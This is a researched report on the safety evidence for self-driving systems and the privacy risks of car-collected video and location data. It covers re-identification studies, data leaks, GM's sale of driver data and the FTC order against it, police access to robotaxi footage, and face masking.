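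Only 64 of the counted crashes involved a driverless Waymo. With a count that small, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The reduction also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

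Waymo's analysis is newer and covers more than five times as many miles. It compares the crash rates of the company's cars with average human crash rates in the areas where they operate. Over the 270 million miles driven in five cities to June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Waymo has an interest in these results, but its overall figure for injury crashes is very close to the one IIHS found for an earlier period using a different method.

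The figure for serious injuries rests on few crashes. In the data to March 2026, Waymo reported a reduction of 94%, or 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even 82% would be a large improvement.

Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Companies reported no fatal crash of a driverless car to the regulator during the IIHS study period, but 50 million miles is less than a fifth of the 275 million in RAND's calculation. Waymo's total is now close to 275 million, but its software changed over the several years it took to drive those miles, and RAND's figure applies only if no deaths occurred over the full distance.

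Waymo's cars still hit people. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's record is therefore little evidence of how its cars would perform on a snowy country lane.

Tesla's supervised system is harder to judge. Customers have driven 10 billion miles with it, about 37 times Waymo's total, but a human was supposed to be watching throughout. If the software steers towards a cyclist and the driver corrects it, the error doesn't appear in crash statistics. Drivers can also miss errors, and IIHS warns that they tire of supervising such systems and often trust them too much. A fair comparison would use similar drivers in similar cars on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off. Comparing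 supervised Teslas with the average American car would mix the effect of the software with those of newer cars, different owners and easier roads.

To assess Tesla's driverless cars as IIHS assessed Waymo's, outsiders would need the number of miles driven with nobody supervising and crash reports detailed enough to judge against the same threshold. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies with driverless cars release little or nothing, according to Teoh and colleagues. The IIHS data also end in December 2024, before Tesla opened its robotaxi service.

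### What customers' cars add

Waymo's experience weakens the case of carmakers that say they need their customers' recordings. Its safety record comes largely from a company fleet. All 5.6 million miles in the study by Baniodeh and colleagues came from Waymo's own cars with trained safety drivers at the wheel. The million customers' cars in the invented example would drive that far in less than five hours. Waymo evidently made a lot of progress with a comparatively small amount of carefully chosen driving, along with costly sensors and detailed maps.

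Company fleets can also look for rare scenes. Waymo's public dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) consists of difficult, rare situations. But coverage varies between datasets. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which proposes generating rare scenes by computer as another alternative, looked for cases such as police officers or road workers directing traffic by hand. It found many more in NVIDIA's data than in the Waymo data it used, which had few or none. Coverage also depends on where a fleet drives, so one that operates only in five sunny cities will miss situations that are common in Norway.

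A developer can also pay for recordings. Uber mounts cameras and other sensors on ordinary cars that outside operators own and drive, and shares the footage with companies developing self-driving systems, according to Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data*. The developer can send these cars where it has little data, and the drivers know they are being paid to record. Bystanders gain little privacy, because a hired car films them just as a customer's car would, and Uber does not blur their faces.

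BMW replies that customers' recordings of rare situations are "indispensable" and that test cars and simulations can't replace them. The company points to the variety of traffic, weather and roads its customers encounter, and the rare-event arithmetic supports its argument. A simulator can generate a thousand variations of a falling mattress, but only after someone has thought to simulate one.

Two further points favour the carmakers. Trained test drivers presumably brake late or drift out of their lane less often than ordinary people, so they produce fewer of the near misses that an emergency braking system learns from. A carmaker's own cars also record the road with the same cameras, mounted at the same height, as the cars that will later use the software. Baniodeh and colleagues list pooling data from different kinds of vehicle as a question for future research, so Waymo's recordings may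 not serve BMW equally well.

The same study suggests that a recording can teach a network more than how the recording car's driver behaved. When the researchers trained networks only on the movements of other road users, the networks still learned to predict the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. Every clip from a customer's car contains such observations, so developers can learn from bystanders' movements as well as from the customer's driving.

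None of this evidence measures how much safer customers' recordings make a car. The Waymo and NVIDIA studies vary the amount of data, not who owned the cars that collected it. Tesla's engineers have described how they used clips from customers' cars to correct their software's mistakes, but that doesn't show how well they would have done with a company fleet. Waymo's crash record can't show the effect of customers' data either, because Waymo differs from a carmaker in its sensors, maps and choice of roads as well as in its data.

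A carmaker could directly test how much customer data add by training two otherwise identical versions of its emergency braking system. Both would train on recordings from test cars, paid drivers and simulation. One would also get clips from customers' cars, and the other would get an equal number of extra clips from the original sources, chosen just as carefully. The company could then test both on near misses from places not in either training set, and publish how often each braked too late or for no reason.

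Next it could release the two versions to randomly chosen groups of customers and compare their crashes. If the customers' clips prevent one crash in twenty, each group would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles for a reliable result, assuming the rate RAND used for human drivers of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A million cars divided into two groups would cover that in less than six months. Tesla and the large carmakers, which are asking the public to accept the recording, are among the few organisations that could run such a trial.

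## What street recordings and location records reveal about people

People who object to cars filming them may have different worries. One is that somebody will identify them by connecting a recording to their name. Another is that somebody will follow them across places and times by linking several recordings, perhaps without learning their name. A third is group inference, which means working out from an image that someone belongs to a group, such as nurses or demonstrators, without learning who the person is.

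To identify a person, an observer needs something that leads to a name, such as a face, a number plate or a house front. To follow a person, the observer needs several recordings with times and places, and a way to tell that the same person is in all of them. One picture can be enough to infer that a person belongs to a particular group, even if software has covered the face. For example, if a car records a child outside a school, a neighbour might recognise the child in the clip. A year of such clips might show that the child walks there alone on Thursdays. Anyone who watches a single clip can guess that the child is a pupil at that school.

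### Finding food vendors in blurred photographs

Franchi and colleagues tested group inference on 25,232,608 dashcam images of New York City, taken between August 2023 and January 2024. An average of 3,444 new images came in every 15 minutes from an area of about 350 square miles, or roughly ten per square mile. Nexar, the dashcam company that supplied the images, had blurred pedestrians' whole bodies, which is more than most companies do.

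The researchers put themselves in the position of an authority, such as the police, that wants to find people who sell or deliver food. New York has about 23,000 street vendors, 96% of them immigrants, and around three-quarters of its mobile food vendors have no permit. The police issued more than 1,200 criminal summonses to street vendors in 2023 and took them to criminal court almost six times as often as in 2019.

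For the first experiment, the team used Cambrian-13B, a freely available model that answers questions about pictures, to look for food trucks in about 500,000 randomly chosen images. This took 2.3 days, and the model identified food trucks in 2,903 images. The researchers checked 2,000 of those by hand and reported that the model was right about 70% of them. (The counts they give, 1,496 right and 645 wrong, add up to 2,141, not 2,000.) The errors included outdoor dining sheds with LED signs and lorries with pictures of food on the side.

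They then used the checked images to train a smaller and much faster detector. Labelling took four hours and training took 44. The detector processed all 25 million images in 36 hours on a single graphics processor. The whole job, including the first pass with Cambrian, took less than six days.

The detector flagged 196,183 images when the confidence threshold for reporting a truck was low. At a high threshold, 90% of its detections in test images were correct, but it found only half of the trucks. That would probably be good enough for an inspector, because a truck that the detector misses in one photograph is likely to appear in another.

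The team also compared the confident detections with the city's records of food truck violations over the same months. The median distance from a violation to the nearest detection was 127 feet (about 39 metres), and the shortest was 36 feet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the busy parts of the city had so many detections that a random street corner there might be just as close to one, and the researchers don't report that comparison. A short distance also doesn't show that the photographed truck was there on the day of the violation. The team did show that anyone with the images could cheaply make a usable map of where food trucks stand.

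The second experiment needed no training. The team used Cambrian to check whether 500,000 images showed a bike rider with a box on their back, because the model handled terms such as "food delivery worker" poorly. In a check of 500 positive answers, 70% were right. The team doesn't say how many riders the model missed. It used the answers to map where delivery workers gather around lunchtime, mostly in Manhattan and parts of Brooklyn. Such a map could be used by the police or by thieves, who have stolen delivery workers' electric bikes worth up to $3,000.

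A map of hotspots may still be roughly right if three in ten detections are wrong, but each wrong detection may concern a real person. Software can also assign people to a group because they are near it, so a woman waiting for a bus beside a demonstration may be counted as a demonstrator.

Franchi and colleagues did not try to identify individuals, so their results don't show how often that would succeed. They depended on Nexar for the images and could not check whether the company had sampled them at random. Food trucks are easy to detect, since they are large and their owners want people to notice them. The team also shows detections of nurses, protesters, police officers and people in religious dress, but gives accuracy figures only for the trucks and the cyclists. One example suggests that these groups can be recognised too. A traffic officer is recognisable under a full-body blur because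 the neon vest and black trousers still show as patches of colour and the figure is on the corner of a junction, where such an officer would stand.

The researchers judge such uses by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. Under this account, it might be proper to give a health department a map that the police should not have.

### A few points on a map

A location record is a list of points, each a place and a time. The usual measure of how much it reveals is the number of points an outsider would need to know to pick out one person's record from all the others. Suppose you know that a colleague was at the station at eight on Monday and at the dentist at three on Tuesday. You search a dataset that has no names for records containing both points. If only one fits, it is your colleague's, and you can also see from it where your colleague was for the rest of the month.

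In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points chosen at random from a person's location record were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million people. Critics replied that such results came from small datasets and that people would no longer stand out in larger ones. One of them, El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million.

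Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of phone records from a million people. The records gave the place to within about a square kilometre and the time to the hour. Two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove, assuming that people move independently of one another, was 22% with four points and 87% with five. Even 22% is far above El Emam's 1%.

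De Montjoye worked on both studies, so results from other groups are useful. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a lower figure for phone users in Shenzhen. Four points singled out nearly 75% of them, and further points raised this only to about 80%.

Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, studied cars instead of phones, using a month of records from 516 camera sites in Guangzhou that read number plates. In a sample of 100,000 vehicles, five sightings were enough to single out about 90%, even when the time was only accurate to half a day. The share would be lower in the full dataset of 14 million vehicles, because the number of cars matching a single sighting grew in proportion to the size of the dataset.

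A location record can be unique without being linked to a name. To make that link, an outsider has to know some of the places and times in the record accurately. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *Anonymization and De-Anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* that earlier researchers either calculated the risk in theory or simulated attacks on artificially created datasets, which leaves open how well their estimates hold in practice.

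### A trip that starts at home

A clip that starts outside a detached house may reveal who lives there, even after the company has deleted the vehicle number. A record of a whole trip from the driveway to a hospital car park also shows where someone from that house went. A second trip that starts in the same driveway is easy to link to the first.

*The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes an early experiment in which Krumm tried to identify 172 drivers from their movements. Krumm used two months of each driver's movements to guess a home address, then looked up the address in a telephone directory. The best method correctly named nine drivers, about 5%. That works poorly for someone who wants to name everybody in a dataset, but a jealous former partner or a private detective would already know the address and would only need to find the trips that start there.

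Less precise locations can also help identify a person if they include home and work. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, Zang and colleagues could pick out up to 35% of phone users from the two phone masts each person used most, if their home and work addresses were available. A GPS position in a driveway is much more precise than the area around a mast.

Location records can also expose passengers. In New York's public taxi records, a code replaced each cab's number, but the method was poor and outsiders worked out the real numbers. Paparazzi photographs often show the number of a celebrity's cab. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* explains that anyone could combine these photographs with the taxi records to track the celebrity's journeys.

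Combining people's location records into counts helps protect their privacy, but not always enough. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) argues that an attacker can recover individual movements even from counts of how many people were in each place, because each person's routine is regular and differs from other people's. Frequent counts for a quiet street are therefore riskier than monthly totals for a busy block.

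### Recognising drivers by how they drive

A driving record without locations may still identify a person, because people brake, accelerate and steer differently. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, published by Enev and colleagues in 2016. Fifteen people drove the same 2009 saloon, first in an isolated car park and then around a fixed 50-mile loop in the Seattle area. The researchers recorded 16 signals, including the brake pedal and the steering angle. After training on 90% of the data, their software told all 15 drivers apart without a mistake. A larger test on real roads, with 276 drivers, reached 76.8% accuracy using only pedal data, according to *Extracting vehicle sensor signals from CAN logs for driver re-identification* (2019).

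Drivers are much harder to identify from everyday driving. Gahr, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Driver Identification via the Steering Wheel*, collected about five months of everyday driving data from 72 Swiss roadside-assistance drivers, who all used the same model of car. They repeated the part of Enev's experiment that relied on the steering wheel alone. The method had been 83% accurate in Seattle, but it was less than 15% accurate with 15 of the Swiss drivers, compared with 7% for guessing.

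Gahr and colleagues then built a neural network that did better, although it needed about four hours of driving from each person to learn from. Its accuracy depended on how long it could observe the driver:

| Drivers to choose from | After 21 seconds | After almost 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 25% | 76% |
| 30 | about 10% | 41% |
| 72 | about 8% | 36% |

Many of the high scores for identifying drivers from sensor data come from a flaw in testing. Researchers often cut each drive into short pieces and put some in the training set and others in the test set. The software can then recognise the drive by its traffic and conditions without learning much about the driver. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, retested an earlier system that had scored over 99% among ten drivers when tested this way. It scored between 17% and 37% when it had to recognise the same people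 on a drive that was not in its training data.

Their own system scored 41% to 66% on unseen drives. They also report a score of 91.7% for 45 drivers from one minute of data, but each person made only one trip, in the same vehicle on the same route, and wore a heart-rate monitor. A carmaker with ordinary customers should expect results closer to the lower figures.

*DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), the largest of these tests in everyday driving, covers 975 hours of driving by 465 people in 115 car models. Given five minutes of driving from each person in a group that was not in its training set, the best system named the right person 44% of the time, about 33 times as often as guessing would. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means never confusing two people, it scored 0.935. The score fell to 0.811 when the researchers compared only stretches with the same car model, similar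 speeds and the same kind of traffic, so the higher score partly reflected differences in cars and driving conditions rather than personal style.

The team also tested video from a forward-facing camera, without data on how the car moved. The video identified drivers about as well, with a score of 0.937, but the score fell to 0.675 under matched conditions. Among drivers of the same car model, it rose to 0.962 because each driver kept driving in their own neighbourhood. This matters for fleet data collection because a clip without a vehicle number still shows the roads its driver uses. The sample consists of people who had fitted their cars with an add-on driving system, so it isn't typical of all motorists.

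Identifying the driver is much easier within a family, because a company that knows which car a recording came from only has to choose between the two or three people who drive that car. In a 2016 study that Gahr and colleagues review, software identified the right driver from the way people drove through turns 77% of the time when there were two possible drivers, and 50% of the time when there were five.

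All of these systems need a named sample of a person's driving before they can identify that person. Without one, they can at best suggest that two recordings come from the same driver, but that could be enough to link clips after a company has deleted the vehicle number.

### Short clips and continuous records

Carmakers can reasonably reply that most of this research used long records, whereas they collect short clips at rare moments. Four points single out a person only if one record contains all four, and once BMW has deleted the vehicle number, four clips from one car are four separate records.

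Saving only occasional clips protects bystanders by making them appear in the company's footage less often. Suppose a woman walks to the station every weekday morning and one car in the programme passes her each time. If the cars uploaded everything, the company would have video of her from every walk. If each car instead drove for an hour a day and saved one two-minute clip a month, it would keep about one minute in 900. She would then appear in a clip about once in 900 walks, or once every three and a half years.

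The result depends on how many such cars are on the road. If ten pass her on each walk, she appears about every four months. She would appear more often if her route crossed a dangerous junction, where hard braking is more common.

The number of recordings also grows with how long a company keeps them. If ten cars pass her on each walk, a company that keeps clips for five years would hold about 14 recordings of her, while one that deletes them after six months would hold one or two. Gao and colleagues found that drawing a fixed number of sightings from four weeks of data instead of two made almost no difference, because people repeat their journeys, so long storage is a problem mainly because it supplies more sightings.

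Someone could use the fourteen recordings to follow her only if they could tell that she appears in all of them. That is difficult if the software has covered her face, though a distinctive coat or a guide dog might be enough to recognise her. If the company receives faces and number plates uncovered, as BMW now can, a computer could search the whole archive for either.

Occasional clips can reveal more than continuous ones if the company keeps a code that links them. Gao and colleagues found that a car was easier to single out from scattered sightings than from the same number of consecutive ones. Cars that follow each other down a main road pass the same cameras in the same order, but few of them also go to the same swimming pool on Saturday. The scattering of clips, which carmakers cite as a safeguard, protects drivers only if the company breaks the link between them.

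Clip length matters most for drivers. A two-minute clip is much closer in length to the 21 seconds in the Swiss study than to the 15 minutes, so a single clip is poor evidence of who was driving. A longer clip would also be more likely to include the start or end of a journey and would show more bystanders.

Making the location less precise gives only limited protection. *There goes Wally* (2018) tried to match the full movement records of 1.2 million people. With times accurate to five minutes, 90% of the records were unique, and with times accurate to an hour, 60% were. When the places were also accurate only to 125 kilometres, 32% could still be matched. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) found that rounding GPS coordinates made people harder to tell apart, though it suggests that much depends on whether a record includes personal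 places such as home and work. A single clip contains far less than a full record, so rounding should protect it better, but it helps little if the video shows a street sign and a house number.

Keeping clips short does the least to prevent inferences about groups. Collecting fewer clips makes it harder to map where delivery workers or protesters gather, but a single frame can expose one person. If a car brakes for a cyclist outside a mosque, the clip may show a man going in to pray, whether or not it includes the driver's vehicle number.

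## How collected data reach employees, thieves, buyers and police

A carmaker collecting video to train its software to recognize cyclists may record a man walking into a mosque. The clip can harm him only if it reaches someone who uses it against him. If an employee passes it to friends, or the police use it to find out who prays there, that is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one given for collecting them.

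Most of the well-documented cases concern general driver data, such as where people parked and how hard they braked, rather than training clips. Only the Tesla case involves recordings that came from the people who labelled images for driving software. A carmaker may guard its training videos better or worse than its other data, so these cases are a poor guide to how often training clips end up with the wrong people.

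### Employees

Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that some staff privately shared sensitive recordings from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. One of them said that staff could see inside people's garages, and one video apparently showed a naked man walking up to a car, according to Fortune (2023). Other recordings showed crashes and road rage. Staff shared the recordings on an internal messaging system, according to The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023).

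Since 2016 Tesla had employed hundreds of people, first in Africa and later in the United States, to label images of pedestrians, street signs and garage doors, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. These employees needed access to customers' recordings to do their jobs, but Tesla failed to control what they did with the images afterwards.

The software also showed staff more than they needed for tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians. Tesla promised that recordings were anonymous, but a former employee told Reuters that programs used at work could show where a recording was made, and so perhaps where the owner lived, according to Kowatek's *Tesla workers shared images from car cameras*.

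It is hard to tell how common the sharing was. Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees, and just over a dozen agreed to answer questions, all anonymously, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images*. Reuters did not obtain any of the recordings, and some former employees said they had seen colleagues share them only for work, such as asking for help. Nine similar accounts are decent evidence that the sharing happened, but they don't show how many people took part or whether it has stopped.

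A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after Reuters' report, according to *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023). US senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to Tesla to ask why its rules and technical measures had failed and whether executives had known. Tesla did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment.

The obvious safeguard is an access log, which records who opened which recording and when. If a thousand labellers each open 200 clips a day, the log grows by 200,000 entries daily, too many for anyone to read. Software can search it for odd patterns, such as 30 people opening a clip that only one of them had to label. But if somebody posts a screenshot in a chat, the log doesn't record which colleagues view it, because they don't need to open the original. Logs probably work best as a deterrent, when employees know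 that someone outside their team checks the logs and that they can be fired for misuse.

A company can also reduce what its staff could misuse by hiding the location from labellers, covering faces whenever the task allows, and discarding footage from inside garages before anyone sees it.

### Thieves

In December 2024 the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reported that outsiders had for months been able to access data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Škodas. Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, kept the data in Amazon's cloud. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of the cars, accurate to about ten centimetres for Volkswagens and Seats.

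The cause was a mistake in setting up Cariad's software, which let outsiders download a copy of a program's working memory. The copy contained the keys to the cloud storage, and encryption does little to protect data from someone who has the keys.

Cariad said it had collected the data to improve batteries and charging software. For that purpose, the cars sent their location when the driver switched off the motor. The hackers could also link cars to their owners' names and contact details. Der Spiegel used the data to trace the movements of two German politicians.

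No known theft followed. Cariad closed the gap after the club reported it, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the gap. But a burglar could have searched the records for houses whose owners were away, and a foreign intelligence service could have looked for cars that parked every day at a military base.

The case also shows how less precise location data can protect drivers. Positions for Audi and Škoda cars were accurate only to about ten kilometres, so the same mistake that exposed the driveways of many Volkswagen drivers revealed little more than the part of the country where an Audi driver had parked. It is hard to see why battery research needed accuracy of ten centimetres for one brand if ten kilometres was enough for another.

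Short retention limits what a thief can copy in a single intrusion. For a car that parks four times a day, a company that keeps parking positions for 30 days holds 120 of them, while one that keeps them for two years holds about 2,900. A thief who stays undetected for months can keep copying new data as they arrive, so short retention works better when the company also detects intruders quickly.

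BMW deletes the vehicle numbers from its clips, so a thief could not simply sort the archive by car. The thief would still get each clip's position and time, and possibly unobscured faces. BMW could reduce that risk by rounding the positions after checking for duplicates, but engineers could then no longer find the exact junction where a function had failed.

### Buyers

From 2020 to 2024, General Motors (GM) sold the names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The data came from OnStar, GM's connected-car service, which can give directions or call an ambulance after a crash. The brokers wanted to build a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices. GM earned about $20 million from its nationwide sales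 to the two brokers.

General Motors sold some drivers' data as often as every three seconds, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in January 2025. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* that customers had lost their car insurance or faced unexpected price rises as a result.

Many customers did not know they had signed up for Smart Driver, the GM feature that collected the driving data. GM's consent screen offered safety and diagnostic notifications, and accepting them also enrolled customers in Smart Driver. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* describes this part of the FTC's complaint. GM argues that its terms allowed the sharing, while customers dispute what they agreed to, as The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute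 consent* (2026) explains.

GM sold driving and location data despite having several of the safeguards that companies usually offer as reassurance. Its privacy policy said that it did not sell such data, and an internal compliance programme required it to tell customers who might receive their information. GM also kept Californians' data long after OnStar needed them and later sold some of what it had kept, which deleting the data on time would have prevented.

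#### The order against GM

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2026, bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile reports on people for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, GM must also get customers' explicit consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with listed exceptions. It must ask separately for each unrelated service and keep the request out of its general terms. It may not make a product worse for people who refuse, unless the product technically needs the data. That rule addresses the problem BMW drivers faced in the earlier Mobileye project, where opting out could mean losing road warnings. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

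The order would put few limits on fleet data collection. It lets GM use the data without consent for research or for developing and improving its technology, as long as GM removes identifying details before giving the data to third parties and does not use the data for marketing. A similar exception applies to the old data that GM had to delete. The order covers precise locations and events such as hard braking, so it would probably apply to the GPS position attached to a clip, but its definition of covered data does not mention images.

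GM must publish a schedule that gives a reason for keeping each type of covered data and a date for deleting it. BMW keeps clips for as long as development requires, which would not meet that standard because it sets no deletion date.

One member of the public asked the FTC to also require GM to log each use of data under the safety exemption and pay for outside audits with public results. The commission replied by letter that it had considered the importance of safe vehicles when it wrote the exemptions, and it left the order unchanged (FTC, 2026). GM instead reports on its own compliance under penalty of perjury, and the commission may inspect its records, interview its staff and pose as a customer. Those powers can uncover a false report, but the commission has to suspect one before it uses them. Regular audits would take place without any suspicion, and public results would let customers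 judge GM's compliance for themselves.

#### What the sales cost GM

The FTC's order contains no fine, but GM has agreed to pay states to settle their claims. California settled for $12.75 million in May 2026. In October, GM agreed to pay about three dozen other states $220 million over claims that it had illegally sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*). That is about $21 per driver. The two settlements total $232.75 million (Walford 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*), almost twelve times what GM reportedly earned from the two brokers. A nationwide private class action was still unresolved in November.

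How well a penalty of twelve times the revenue deters a company from selling data depends on the chance of being caught. If a company expects regulators to catch one such scheme in twenty, selling the data would still be profitable on average, leaving aside legal costs and lost customers. California's regulator announced an investigation of connected cars in 2023, but GM's sales became widely known through The New York Times in 2024. Audits and access logs make penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection.

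#### Where other cars send their data

In a study published in September 2026, Northeastern University and Consumer Reports examined 21 vehicles and 30 phone apps that drivers use to lock or find their cars. They found that cars sent locations, vehicle identification numbers and other identifiers to large technology companies, according to Consumer Reports' *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds*.

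This shows that the data travel beyond the carmaker, but a transfer is not necessarily a sale. A technology company may supply the map on the dashboard or store data on the carmaker's instructions, as Amazon did for Cariad. Finding out whether the company also uses the data for advertising would require access to its contracts or internal records. A sample of 21 vehicles can't represent every model on the road.

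The consequences are worse for some drivers than for others. *On the Road to Risk*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, singles out victims of domestic violence, for whom a leaked location can be physically dangerous.

### Police

Police in San Francisco were using video from robotaxis by 2022. A three-page training guide told officers that the cars record their surroundings continuously and that investigators had obtained footage several times, according to Axios' *Self-driving cars could be potential crime witnesses*. A police spokesman denied that the department used the cars to watch people secretly, but would not say how often it had asked for video. In 2025, video from a Waymo with a clear view of a hit-and-run in Los Angeles helped the police investigation, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026).

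Published counts of police requests for data from self-driving cars are poor. The digital rights group EFF cites a Bloomberg investigation that found at least nine warrants served on a self-driving car company in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. That total covers every Google service as well as Waymo, which has the same parent company, so it is almost no help in estimating how many requests involved robotaxis.

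#### What the footage can solve

A hit-and-run investigation can stall when police don't get the car's video. Of 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in Phoenix between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). In a 2023 case, a driver hit a Waymo with two passengers inside and fled. A passenger photographed the number plate, and officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video, but they never received it and the case went inactive.

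Waymo told the site that it generally requires a warrant or court order and challenges requests that are too broad or lack a legal basis. The police records describe requests, so a warrant might have produced the video. Two outside experts suspected that Waymo was protecting itself from liability or from evidence of its cars braking for no reason, but neither offered proof. Still, a company that controls the only good recording of a crash can have reasons other than privacy for withholding it.

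#### The civil liberties objection

EFF worries most that a fleet of cars could build up a record of people's commutes, visits to friends and trips to a doctor or lawyer, and that pedestrians don't suspect police can use this record. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared that police would use the video. Neuman found no evidence that police did so there, but Gizmodo reports that police have used Waymo footage in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena. People may stay away from a lawful demonstration because they expect to be filmed, even if nobody requests the recording.

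The security expert Bruce Schneier told Neuman that a camera inside a robotaxi is like a taxi driver glancing in the mirror, and that some supervision of passengers makes sense. The comparison is fair when the camera is watching for damage such as slashed seats. It works less well for cameras that record the street, because a taxi driver has no recording of every pavement they passed last month.

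The scope of a police request matters as much as whether a judge has approved it. In a hit-and-run, police know the place and the time to within minutes, and a few seconds of video from one car may be enough. If they request all footage from around a city square during a demonstration, they will receive images of thousands of people who are not suspects. A warrant protects those people only if the judge limits the area and time it covers and what officers may do with their images.

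A warrant rule also does not stop a company from contacting the police itself. In July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, and called the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. The police defended their response on the grounds that they had received a report of a firearm. In 2022 Cruise, another robotaxi company operating in San Francisco, said it might share footage voluntarily if public safety was at risk.

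Customers' cars that save only short clips of hard braking and near misses would give police less footage than robotaxis do, though a clip might show the moments before a crash. Deleting clips soon after they are collected would leave police with less of this evidence. A company could reduce that loss by keeping the relevant clip when police report a crash and deleting the rest on schedule.

### Safeguards after a change of policy or owner

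A company that has kept all its promises for years can still get a new chief executive or owner. The table shows what would then happen to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | If the company changes its policy | If the company changes owner |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | It can stop keeping or checking them unless a law or order requires them | The new owner can do the same |
| Short retention | Deleted data stay deleted, but it can keep new data longer | The buyer gets only what is left, but can keep it longer |
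| Deletion of vehicle numbers | Old clips stay without numbers, but new ones may keep them | The buyer can't restore old numbers, but can keep new ones |
| Warrant requirement | A company rule can end at once; a legal requirement remains | Only a legal requirement is sure to remain |
| Outside audits | Voluntary audits can end; those under a law or order continue | They continue if the law or order covers the buyer |
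| Penalties | They still apply to breaches of a law or order | They depend on the law, the terms of sale and whether an order covers the buyer |

A company has less freedom to change how it uses data it already holds than data it has yet to collect. Gateway Learning, an American education company, promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data collected under the old one. The FTC took action in 2004, and the company settled. A carmaker that did the same with clips it had already collected would risk similar action in the United States if a regulator found out.

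The FTC's order against GM binds the company's "successors and assigns", so a firm that took over the business would also have to follow it. GM must notify the FTC within 14 days of a merger, a sale or a bankruptcy filing. But the notice may come after the deal, and the order does not require the FTC's approval, so a buyer could get the data before the FTC had checked its plans.

A law that limits how buyers may use data can protect people even when a carmaker breaks its promises. GM sold Californians' driving data just as it sold other people's, but the state's investigation found that their insurance premiums had not risen as a result. The likely reason is that California does not let insurers use driving data to set prices.

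## Hiding faces and number plates, and what it costs training

Masking faces and number plates can keep protecting bystanders after other safeguards have failed. If the faces in a clip are well covered, an employee, thief or police officer who opens it learns less about the people in it, even if the company has since been sold. But masking protects only the faces and plates that the software finds, and some developers fear that masked images are worse for training.

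### From finding a face to covering it

Most masking software finds faces and plates with a detector, a neural network trained to draw boxes around them. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software masks only the boxes that score above a threshold. With a low threshold, the software masks more faces, but also more things that only look like faces. *DRIVE-C* (2026), which presents a set of driving videos, describes a fallback for doubtful cases, in which the software can mask a larger area based on the whole person or vehicle.

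*Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) describes FM-ANONYMIZE, a program from November 2026 that needs no specially trained detector. It uses SAM 3, a general-purpose model that outlines the objects named in a text prompt. The prompts are "person", "face" and 17 things that may carry a plate, such as cargo bikes and caravans. The program then enlarges the image of each vehicle and searches it again for plates and occupants, because a distant plate may be only a few pixels wide. Without the enlarged search, the share of plates it covered in the researchers' own recordings fell from 93.4% to 81.5%.

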